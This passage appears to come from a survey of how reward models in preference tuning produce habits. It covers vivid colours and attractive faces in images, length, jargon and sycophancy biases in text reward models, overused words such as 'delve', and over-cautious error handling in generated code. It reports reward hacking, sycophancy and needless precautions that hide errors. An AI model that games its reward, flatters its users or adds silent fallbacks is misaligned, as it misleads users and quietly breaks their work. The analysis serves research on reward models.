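ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, is the team's own addition. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads both images and text, whether a picture contains artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". The team refined the question rather than retraining the model. They started with a simple wording, collected the images the model misclassified, had a language model propose better wordings, and kept the ones that worked best. This took only about 200 labelled images. The paper does not say whether these were separate from the 202 test pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat too high.

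Adding ArtifactReward to the training rewards is a useful check on the diagnosis, because a penalty for artifacts would change little if Janus-Pro could not draw any better. The addition raised the larger version's realism grade from 0.47 to 0.66 when training with HPS, and from 0.52 to 0.63 when training with the detector. The generator could evidently make more realistic pictures, but the original rewards did too little to encourage them.

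However, some of that gain may not come from fixing limbs and rackets. The question's final wording includes "irregular lighting" along with blending errors and object placement, and the pictures came out less saturated as well as less distorted. ArtifactReward therefore seems to penalise the taste for vivid colour as well as the distortions. The HPS-trained model's aesthetic grade fell from 0.65 to 0.58, as one would expect if its pictures lost some of that colour.

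Two rewards that favour different image qualities can limit each other's effects, and combining HPS with the detector did produce steadier, more moderate changes. But combining rewards adds no penalty for a defect that neither one penalises, such as an extra limb.

### The same taste in different generators

Hong and colleagues cite DRaFT, a 2023 method for training diffusion models on a reward. Its developers had already noticed that images lost variety and took on visual patterns particular to each reward. More recent work measures these patterns and traces one of them to the votes.

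Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. For each task the generator produced 16 candidates. A reward model picked the best and the worst, and the team trained the generator on these pairs with DPO. They repeated this with nine reward models and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Two of the reward models left especially clear signatures. HPSv2, the version of HPS that Hong and colleagues also used, led to bright, busy, vivid pictures. PickScore, trained on the choices of people who had generated pictures for themselves, led to dimmer, plainer and more muted ones. GPT-4 graded the results:

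| Generator | Reward model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The direction is the same in both generators, but the difference in colour is 10.6 points for BrushNet and only 1.2 for FLUX.1 Fill. One reason is that FLUX.1 Fill changed less in training. Its HPSv2 score rose by 0.13 on the main benchmark, compared with 0.31 for BrushNet.

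The effect of a reward also depends on how the model's images looked before tuning. BrushNet's were already vibrant, so tuning with HPSv2 gave them glaring light and unnatural colours. FLUX.1 Fill's were plain, and the same reward made them more attractive. GPT-4's overall grades followed the same pattern, with BrushNet scoring higher when tuned with PickScore than with HPSv2 (82.7 against 79.9) and FLUX.1 Fill scoring slightly higher with HPSv2 (84.7 against 84.2). Someone who saw only the FLUX.1 Fill images would have no reason to suspect a bias in HPSv2.

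To find where the tastes came from, Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from the votes behind each reward model and had GPT-4 grade the winning and losing pictures. In the HPSv2 votes, winners scored 1.4 points higher than losers for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In the PickScore votes, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2.

This supports only half of the contrast. HPSv2 apparently learned a taste for vividness from its votes, though the winning images may also have been more vivid because better generators made them. PickScore's votes show hardly any preference in either direction. The trained models' grades have no untuned baseline for comparison, so "dim and muted" means only dimmer and more muted than HPSv2, and PickScore may simply lack HPSv2's taste for vividness.

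### How fast a taste takes over

The reward determines how the pictures change, while the training method influences how far they go. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, a larger model that also scores pictures, they grew unnaturally dark instead. Vivid colours have now appeared with HPSv2 in Janus-Pro, BrushNet and FLUX.1-dev, so it is hard to attribute them to any single generator.

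After training on HPSv2, the generator's scores fell on all three benchmarks that check whether a picture matches its prompt, on one of them from 61.3 to 58.8. Other reward models would not have revealed this decline, because the generator's scores on PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score rose slightly. A second reward model is a poor check on the first if both learned from similar votes.

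Wang and colleagues explain the collapse by the way GRPO uses scores. For each prompt the generator draws a group of pictures, eight in this case, and each picture's influence on training is its

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Eight pictures whose scores differ by about 0.001 therefore push the model as hard as eight whose scores differ by about 0.1. In the ideal formula exp(δ/β), dividing the reward by a standard deviation s is the same as replacing β with sβ. As the scores in a group get closer together, the effective β falls, and even a very slight taste can dominate the model's output.

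Their remedy replaces each picture's score with its win rate, the share of the other pictures in the group that it beats. In a control, they computed the win rates from the same UnifiedReward scores as before. The pictures drifted into darkness much less, even though the reward model was unchanged.

The explanation from tiny score differences cannot be complete, though, because ranking exaggerates them too. Eight nearly equal pictures still get win rates from 0 to 1. Ranking does limit the influence of an outlier. In a group of eight, one extreme picture can have an advantage of up to 2.6 with scores, but only about 1.5 with win rates if there are no ties. If the darkest picture in a group often had an unusually high score, this limit could explain the improvement, but the paper does not test that.

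Long training can also bring out flaws that a short run would not reveal. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that scores an image in the compressed form a diffusion model works in, before it is converted to pixels. This saves a lot of memory, and over 150 training steps a separate score, PickScore, rose along with the reward. But longer training led to unrequested objects and a drift in style. The team also warns that their reward model may give too little weight to flaws in the fine detail of the finished image. Such a weakness would come from the reward model's input, so more careful raters would not remove it.

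### When the raters share the taste

Reward models can share a taste as well as a blind spot, so comparing them doesn't always show which one caused a habit. If they all learned from people who liked the same thing, the resulting habit would appear under all of them, just like the duplicate limbs. Scoring pairs of images separates the two cases, because a shared taste raises the scores and a blind spot leaves them unchanged.

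Attractive faces are the best-documented example. For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, then everyone rated each face's attractiveness.

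The analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so a generator's mistakes could not affect the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when they were asked to judge aesthetics (p = 0.028 for the difference). Participants rated attractiveness last, so their earlier rankings may have influenced those ratings.

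The team then looked for the same preference in reward models. They edited 100 face photographs along 40 attributes, such as hair colour, age and attractiveness, and measured how the scores changed with the strength of each edit. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five preference-trained models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. In the fifth, ImageReward, it ranked fourth, at 0.30. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlations for CLIP, a general network for matching images with text on which several of these reward models build. The preference for attractive faces therefore seems to come from the votes.

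ImageReward's lower figure fits the experiment with the raters. Its developers told their raters to judge fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, with less emphasis on personal taste than in the other datasets. ImageReward was also the best of the existing reward models at spotting artifacts in Hong's test. Its raters may have looked more closely at the pictures, which would explain both results, but the reward models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

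For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the team tried to raise the HPSv2.1 score by adjusting only the random noise from which the generator starts. With PixArt-α, 20 steps of adjustment raised the faces' average attractiveness, as estimated by a separate network, from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, even though it takes the prompt into account and should have favoured unattractive faces.

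Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments isolates attractiveness completely. An edit that makes a face more attractive may also make it younger or smoother. When they trained generators on the reward models, the faces became more attractive, but also younger and more often female, with fewer artifacts. The results from photographs, edits and training agree, so a preference for attractive faces is likely, but its exact boundaries remain uncertain.

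### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

The conflict between prompt and taste extends well beyond faces. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request things that raters usually mark down, such as blur, gloom, clashing colours or a chaotic composition. An image generator made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. The team gave reward models the rewritten prompt and both pictures. A language model had already judged which picture fitted that prompt better, and its judgements agreed well with people's.

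CLIP scored the better-fitting picture higher in 91% of cases, and BLIP, a similar network without preference training, did so in 97%. The figure was 85% for PickScore, 76% for ImageReward, 57% for HPSv2.1 and 38% for HPSv3. The rewritten prompts were evidently not too difficult to interpret, since the simpler networks, CLIP and BLIP, usually ranked the pictures correctly. HPSv3's result is also well below the 50% expected from a model that can't tell which picture fits better. Its preference for conventional beauty usually outweighed the request.

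The same result appears with emotions in a simpler setting. In a conference poster, Guo and colleagues describe a test with edited versions of one face. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 preferred the happy face 81% of the time, while BLIP did so 4% of the time.

PickScore is an exception. It strongly favours attractive faces when the prompt is neutral, but its scores mostly followed the prompt when the prompt asked for an ugly scene. The two tests used different pictures, so the comparison is loose, but a reward model can apparently favour a certain look by default and still score by the prompt when it asks for something else.

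Generators trained on such rewards reflect those preferences. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, the image it generated from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the image it generated from the ordinary caption. Users who only ask for cheerful streets will never notice this failure, which becomes obvious when someone asks for a blurred, lonely street and gets a crisp, cheerful one.

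One view is that the reward models' preference for attractive faces is a proxy rather than something people really prefer. Mannering's participants favoured attractive faces even when asked to judge image quality, which does not depend on how attractive a face is. Developers who use such votes to measure quality are therefore also measuring attractiveness. HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are meant to reward images that fit the prompt, but they can favour images that contradict it. On this view, a model that produces a beautiful face when asked for a plain one is reward hacking in the full sense.

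The other answer is that the learning worked. People do like attractive faces and pleasant pictures, and many raters had instructions to say what they liked. Guo and colleagues take this view, attributing the models' behaviour to what developers aligned them to rather than to a technical failure. But they object to that aim, because a population's average preference may not be any one person's preference, and a user who asks for something else should get it.

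Both answers can be right, for different prompts. For "a photo of a face", an attractive face is a reasonable guess at what most users want. For "a photo of an unattractive face", the same taste contradicts the only information the user has given. Neither study shows how raters vote after reading the contrary prompt, because Mannering's participants ranked faces without any prompt and Guo's human judges assessed which picture fitted the prompt, not which one they would vote for. If raters who had read that prompt still voted for the attractive face, the reward model would have reproduced their votes accurately, and the fault would lie in the votes. If they voted for the plain face, the reward model would have extended a preference from ordinary prompts to prompts where its own raters did not hold it.

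### The "AI look"

Many people can recognise a generated picture by its rich colour, soft light, smooth skin and general pleasantness, which users call the "AI look". Much of this look matches the tastes described above, and one company that makes image generators has attributed the look to averaging.

Krea released its own version of Flux in July 2025, partly to get rid of the look. According to Guo and colleagues, Krea's developers found systematic biases in popular aesthetic reward models and argued that averaging people's tastes produces a compromise that satisfies no one. They tuned their generator to their own taste instead.

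An invented example shows how votes can produce such a compromise. In it, half the raters love vivid pictures, half love muted ones, and everyone likes a moderate picture almost as much as their favourite. Raters who love vivid pictures choose vivid over moderate 73% of the time and moderate over muted 98% of the time. The percentages are the same for the other half, with vivid and muted swapped. The moderate picture is nobody's favourite, but it wins (27% + 98%) / 2, or about 62.5%, of its comparisons with either extreme. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a score advantage of about 0.51. At β = 0.1, the ideal tuned policy multiplies the odds of moderate over vivid by about 165. A generator that had drawn all three kinds equally often would now draw moderate pictures about 99% of the time.

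Averaging can therefore explain why tuned pictures look alike. It explains their gloss less well, since a compromise between vivid and muted should be moderate. A taste that most raters share is a better explanation for the gloss, and the HPSv2 votes show one, with winning pictures more colourful than losing ones. Guo and colleagues suggest, without measurements, that the look may also reinforce itself, because people who see polished pictures everywhere come to regard them as normal, and their votes then train the next reward model.

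Krea's generator gives some evidence that preference tuning does not inevitably produce the look. In the experiment with deliberately ugly prompts, it followed the prompts better than any other Flux model tested. Its HPSv3 score, used here to measure conventional beauty, dropped by 4.4 points when the prompt asked for ugliness, compared with 3.2 for Flux Dev and 1.1 for DanceFlux. But Krea started from a version of the model that had not been through aesthetic tuning, while DanceFlux started from Flux Dev, which probably had. The difference could come from whose taste the developers chose, how heavily they tuned the model, or which model they started with.

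## Telling correlated features apart in text

The features of a written answer are hard to separate because they often occur together. The answer that people prefer is often longer than the alternative, has more headings and lists, sounds more confident and is more correct. If a tuned model writes long, confident lists, the reward may have favoured length, formatting or confidence, or only the correctness that came with them.

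### When the reward seems to favour length

Suppose the cooking assistant writes 200 recipes, half long and half short, and a reward model scores them. A recipe counts as complete if it gives every quantity and cooking time.

| | Average score, long recipes | Average score, short recipes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.9 (80 recipes) | 2.0 (30 recipes) | −0.1 |
| Incomplete | 0.9 (20 recipes) | 1.0 (70 recipes) | −0.1 |
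| All | 1.7 | 1.3 | +0.4 |

Among both complete and incomplete recipes, the long ones score 0.1 lower than the short ones, so the reward model penalises length. Long recipes still have a higher overall average because 80 of the 100 are complete, compared with 30 of the short ones. Anyone who compares only the overall averages will wrongly conclude that the reward favours length.

Tuning on this reward can make recipes longer, even though the reward includes a small penalty on length. At β = 0.5, the ideal formula raises the share of long recipes from 50% to 63%, because it favours complete recipes and most of those are long. At β = 0.1, practically every recipe is complete, so the length penalty matters more and the share returns to about 50%. At β = 0.05, it falls to 27%. The same reward can therefore produce a visible habit of long or short answers, depending on how hard the developers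 optimise.

Splitting the table by completeness works because completeness is the only other feature in the example. Real answers also differ in spelling, tone, layout and vocabulary, and an investigator can match them only on features they think of.

### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual pair, two answers to one prompt that differ as nearly as possible in a single feature, removes the need to list all the others. The measure is the average reward difference over many pairs:

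average of [ r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without the feature) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the score. For length in the invented recipes, this gives −0.1, where the simple comparison gave +0.4. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses this quantity, which statisticians call an average treatment effect, to define how strongly a reward model responds to a feature. It also defines separate effects for removing a feature from answers that have it and adding it to answers that lack it. The two can differ a lot. For example, removing the warning about raw egg from a mayonnaise recipe might lower its score by many points, while adding one to a toast recipe would not raise its score.

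Writing thousands of pairs by hand is impractical, so Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite existing answers, changing only one feature. But GPT-4o also corrected typos nearly every time. One test changed whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect the score. A review full of typos that began with "It" scored −7.6. The rewrite began with "Great", had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that the reward model takes off two points for an opening vowel.

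The team solves this by rewriting the rewrite and comparing the two versions. The second rewrite restored "It" but not the typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the difference is zero, which is correct. The team then took reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to a growing share of their words. The estimates from simple averages and single rewrites fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

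The correction also changes conclusions about reward models in use. For several leading models, simple averages gave much larger effects of length than double rewrites did, and Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of simple averaging. Developers built one of these models to reduce another's length bias. Measured with double rewrites, it had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

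Double rewriting works only if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add the same number of points whether or not the feature is present. Corrected typos meet the first condition, but the side effects of changing an answer's length may not. A language model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. The two versions then differ in information as well as length, and a second rewrite will not cancel the difference in information.

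### Flattery, fluff and fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applies double rewriting to five features that people often complain about in chatbots: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Vagueness here means making many broad claims where a few specific ones would be more useful.

The study used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote that version to weaken it again. The two rewrites formed a pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data (Skywork), scored the pairs. Three LLM judges, which are language models prompted to choose the better answer, also compared them.

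The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, but the rate varied widely between features. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

A reward model that chooses the jargon-heavy response in 47.5% of pairs does not favor jargon overall. It mostly fails to penalize jargon where people would, so jargon looks more like a flaw the model misses, similar to the extra limbs in images, than a feature it rewards. Length looks more like a feature it rewards, though fairly mildly.

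The LLM judges chose the more sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, people chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. So if a tuned model flatters its users, an LLM judge is a more likely cause than one of these reward models.

The human votes are also uncertain, so some of the disagreement between reward models and people must come from noise in the votes. For length, the published agreement rate implies that the three voters were unanimous on only about one in six of the pairs with a clear majority.

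The sample pairs in the paper also differ in more than the intended feature. A short answer about exercise mentions heart health, muscles and stress. Its longer version adds jogging, cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, so it contains more advice and jargon. In another pair, the vague answer is a list of points with headings and the specific one is prose. Reward models score lists so highly that the list format may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness. Double rewriting cannot correct this, because the layout changes together with the vagueness.

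To find where the preferences came from, the team examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Like the earlier comparisons, these don't control for other differences between the answers.

Such comparisons can be misleading, and jargon is an example. People chose answers with jargon slightly more than half the time in the training data, but only about a fifth of the time in pairs built to isolate jargon. Different voters and questions may explain part of the gap. But jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies expertise, and the original voters may have been choosing the expertise. To tell the two apart, a reward model needs pairs that contain one without the other.

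Bharadwaj and colleagues then made pairs of this kind by taking training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and using GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Choice of the version with more of it | Disagreement with people |
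|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. But only the results for vagueness and jargon clearly improved. For structure, the new data penalised something people like, so there was little room to improve.

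The retraining shows that a few hundred pairs can shift a reward model's preferences. It is weaker evidence that the original votes created those preferences, because new examples could override a preference wherever it came from.

### Did raters like "delve"?

Overused words should be a good test of whether preference tuning causes a habit, because single words are easier to count than vagueness and easier to change than length.

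The overuse is well established. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined 15 million abstracts and projected each word's frequency forward from 2021 and 2022. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected, and "underscores" in about 14 times as many. Nearly all the words with unexpected increases that year were style words, whereas during the pandemic nearly all had concerned the subject matter, such as "remdesivir". Kobak and colleagues estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

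These figures show which words chatbots favour, but not why. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for the cause using 21 such words. They found that ChatGPT used the words far more often than scientific abstracts, news or Wikipedia do. This counts against the possibility that it simply repeats the word frequencies in its pretraining text, although its actual training data is not public.

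Another theory is that "delve" is common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, where AI companies have recruited raters. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries. But most countries' sections contain only about a million words. "Delve" appeared about 0.6 times per million words in medical abstracts from 2020. If everyday use is similar, even a country that used it ten times as often would have only about six examples in its section, so the corpus is too small to confirm or rule out the theory.

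Juzek and Ward also tested raters' taste directly by asking 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without words like "delve". The participants showed no significant preference overall but tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with chatbots. If so, the test came too late to show what raters liked before "delve" became notorious.

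A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), tried to avoid this problem. Juzek and Ward first had the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, continue the same 9,853 abstracts. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 124.9 times in the tuned version's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, though the exact ratio means little because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in a sample of about two million words. The increase must have come after pretraining, but the tuned version had been through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of people's votes.

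To test whether raters prefer the words that tuning had made more common, Juzek and Ward had the tuned Llama write many versions of each abstract. They paired versions of similar length, one with many of these words and one with few, and excluded any version that contained "delve" or other notorious words. They recruited 400 people, most of them in Africa because companies often hire raters in the Global South. After removing careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words (p < 0.01).

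At β = 0.1, even a 52.4% preference would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6. But the p-value treats every rating as independent, although there were only 30 pairs and each person rated up to 20 of them. The study also includes a regression that allows for this, but its reported test compares the 52.4% with zero rather than 50%. The regression's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time.

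The raters also did not favor "nuanced", the word that had increased most. They chose the version with more of the words in 54.5% of ratings when it did not contain "nuanced", but in only 46.6% when it did. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had. They also acknowledge that the versions could differ in sentence structure or other features, so the pairs are not perfect counterfactuals.

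Neither study rules out supervised fine-tuning as the cause, and a related habit provides some evidence for it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Pretraining frequency explains this poorly, since "serendipity" ranks 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 words the models chose. Parikh also examined models released from intermediate stages of three open training pipelines. Supervised fine-tuning moved the models furthest towards the answers that most models give, and later stages changed little. Raters' taste could still contribute indirectly if the fine-tuning examples came from preference-tuned models, as some did in the goblin case.

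Preference tuning does not always produce such habits either. *Not X, but When* (2026) found that a Mandarin construction appears 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters in text from commercial models, compared with 0.9 in human text. Of 12 open models from various stages of training, including some tuned with DPO, ten used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. The habit must therefore depend on something in the commercial models' data or training beyond the general method of preference tuning.

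The taste of one company's raters also can't fully explain why models overuse some words. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with a human baseline and found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of them. Similar raters across companies, similar pretraining text, or training on other models' outputs could each explain this.

The evidence that these words become more common after pretraining is strong, but the evidence that raters' taste is responsible is weak. Some later explanations depend heavily on raters' taste being the cause. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of sentences that reject one description to offer another, reasons that if preference tuning can make a word more common, it can do the same to a construction. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference and that it made no comparison with a base model.

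### When the reward is a bundle

Counterfactual pairs work best when the reward depends on a few features that someone can name and change. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found that reward models also learn incidental details of how researchers collected the votes.

They trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair of answers was in the training set 20 times and outside it five times. Their measure of memorisation is

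P(correct choice, pair in training) − P(correct choice, pair held out)

where P is the average probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. If the model does well on a pair either way, it can rely on patterns learned from other pairs. If it does well only after training on the pair, it has memorised that case.

One dataset, PRISM, contained answers from 21 chatbots. The identities of the two chatbots in each pair of answers were among the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward model's input didn't include the chatbots' names, so it must have distinguished them by style. It gave higher scores to the styles of chatbots that people usually preferred. When people chose an answer from a less popular chatbot, the reward model often got the pair wrong unless that pair was in its training data.

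In the second dataset, where competing answers came from the same chatbot, the artefact was a group of users recruited in a second wave to include more people with less education. The reward models predicted these users' choices much less well on new pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or conversation topics that would explain this.

The reward models also relied too much on length and on whether an answer complied with the request. They easily predicted that people would choose the longer or more compliant answer, but had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal or a one-word answer.

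These results complicate the search for a single proxy feature. A chatbot's style combines length, layout, vocabulary, tone and other features. If the reward model responds to the combination, changing any one part may barely affect the reward, even though the whole style earns a large bonus. A policy tuned on that reward could then copy a popular chatbot's mannerisms, including ones that no rater noticed. "Delve" could have spread this way, but nobody has tested this. Memorised exceptions are even harder to describe, because they may have nothing in common except that they appeared in the training data.

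Verhoeven and colleagues caution that their results are associations, and that five held-out runs per pair give imprecise estimates. The features they recorded explained only a third to two-fifths of the variation in memorisation. A smaller repeat of the study with a larger model led to the same conclusions. They did not tune a policy on these reward models, so it is unknown which artefacts would become visible habits.

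The position of a feature can matter as well. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the Skywork data after cutting off the end of every answer. Accuracy on RewardBench was 76.4% with the first 40% of each answer and 69.9% with the first quarter, compared with 75.9% for complete answers. A reward model trained on complete answers may also use the later parts, but high accuracy does not show that it does. A test of whether the reward favours confidence should therefore vary the opening sentence as well as the conclusion, since a reward model that responds strongly to a confident opening might not respond to a confident conclusion.

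## Coding habits with and without a reward behind them

On 9 October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained on X that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions" when they write code. An exception is the signal a program gives when an operation such as division by zero fails. Unless other code handles it, the program stops and reports where the failure happened, which is often what a programmer wants. Karpathy wrote that he didn't know what AI companies were doing to the models during reinforcement learning, and asked, half in jest, for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions". Many programmers inferred that training had punished models for code that crashes.

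Karpathy's own example is weak evidence that the habit is common. It was a picture of a function that divides one number by another. Several replies quoted one of the function's messages, "Division succeeded without known trauma". One reader suspected sarcasm, and another wanted to see the prompt.

The habit is easier to examine in a small invented function that converts grams to kilograms for a recipe program:

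```python
def to_kilograms(grams):
    if grams is None:
        return 0.0
    try:
        return grams / 1000
    except ZeroDivisionError:
        return 0.0
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

If the rest of the program always supplies a number, `return grams / 1000` is enough. The handler for division by zero can never run, because the divisor is always 1000. The last handler is harmful because if someone later passes in the text "500 g", the function returns 0 and the recipe calls for no flour, with no error message.

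At least four things could have put the handlers there:

| Possible cause | How it would work | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' taste | People or LLM judges choose the function that looks more careful | Higher scores for functions that differ only in having the handlers |
| A penalty for crashes | The reward is lower for a program that stops with an exception than for one that returns a wrong answer | The code of the reward, or a training run without the penalty |
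| Imitation | Pretraining or fine-tuning data contained many such functions | A high rate in copies of the model saved before reinforcement learning |
| No reward at all | The handlers leave the score unchanged, so training doesn't remove them | Equal scores with and without the handlers |

Imitation and a lack of reward can work together. The model may have learned the handlers by imitation and kept them because nothing penalized them.

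### How much a pass/fail reward can add

A popular explanation is that newer models learn to check everything because they are rewarded for code that works at the first attempt. They lose the whole reward if the code has a bug, but redundant checks don't reduce it. This explanation doesn't require raters or a special penalty.

The ideal formula for a tuned policy limits how far this can go. Under a pass/fail reward and a low β, handlers end up about as common as they were among the starting model's passing solutions, so training multiplies their odds by about

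(share of solutions with handlers that pass) / (share of solutions without handlers that pass)

If 66% of solutions with handlers pass and 60% of the others do, solutions with handlers pass 1.1 times as often, and their share rises from 20% to about 22%. The effect is strong only when handlers often determine whether the code passes. On a hard problem where 30% of solutions with handlers pass and only 3% of the others do, solutions with handlers pass 10 times as often, and their share rises from 20% to 71%. A model could then also add handlers on problems where they make no difference.

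Suppose instead that crashes are penalized, so that a wrong answer earns 0 and a crash earns −0.5. On a problem that the model never solves, the penalty is the only difference in reward between its attempts. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a wrong answer over a crash by exp(5), or about 148. Writing a function that returns 0.0 whatever happens would then be a very good way to avoid the penalty. This fits the popular inference well, but Karpathy offered no evidence that any company uses such a penalty.

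### Repairs that change too much

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured over-editing, which means changing more code than a repair requires. They took 400 short Python problems with working solutions and inserted one or two small bugs into each solution, so undoing the bugs gave a known minimal repair. The measure is

excess = d(model's repair, buggy code) − d(minimal repair, buggy code)

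where d counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. An excess of 0 means that the model's edit was no larger than the minimal one.

In one case, to fix a function with a single wrong line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including several kinds of input check. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. To measure how common this was, GPT-5.5 labeled 8,195 passing repairs by five leading models. Of the 530 with the most unnecessary editing, 64.2% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks. The rates for smaller edits suggest that about a quarter of all the passing repairs did.

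The habit is therefore common, and the tests did not require it. These results don't show whether reinforcement learning made it more common, because Zhu and colleagues compared the models with a minimal repair and not with the models' earlier checkpoints.

When the prompt also asked the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 model settings, and the share of repairs that passed rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. If the extra code had helped repairs pass, asking for less of it should have lowered that share. These results give little support to the idea that models add code because it helps them pass tests, though the tests that companies use in training may reward caution more than these do.

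The models also differed a great deal. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average excess of 0.07 and passed 91.8% of the tasks under the plain prompt, while GPT-5.5 had an excess of 0.30 and passed 80.8%. Repairs evidently don't have to be bulky to work.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning on different rewards. When they rewarded only correctness, the model passed 73.5% of new tasks with an average excess of 0.189. When they also subtracted the excess from the reward, it passed 78.2% with an excess of 0.050. A model can therefore still make bulky repairs after training on a reward that never favours them. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether the correctness reward made the repairs bulkier or left their size unchanged.

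### Do people like the extra caution?

The rater votes used to train commercial coding models are not public, so the theory that raters prefer careful-looking code is hard to test directly. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It uses 200 pairs of tasks for coding agents, which are models that run commands and edit files over many steps. In each pair, one version contains a fact that makes some precaution pointless, and the other lacks it. Across eight models, agents took the precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs even when the fact was present. They still completed the task in 92.7% of those runs.

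The tasks closest to `to_kilograms` are those in which the project's own code or files show that a failure cannot occur, for instance when type checks already exclude the bad input. On average, agents guarded against the failure in 39.2% of runs without this evidence and 30.2% of runs with it, so most of the guarding persisted even when the evidence showed it was unnecessary.

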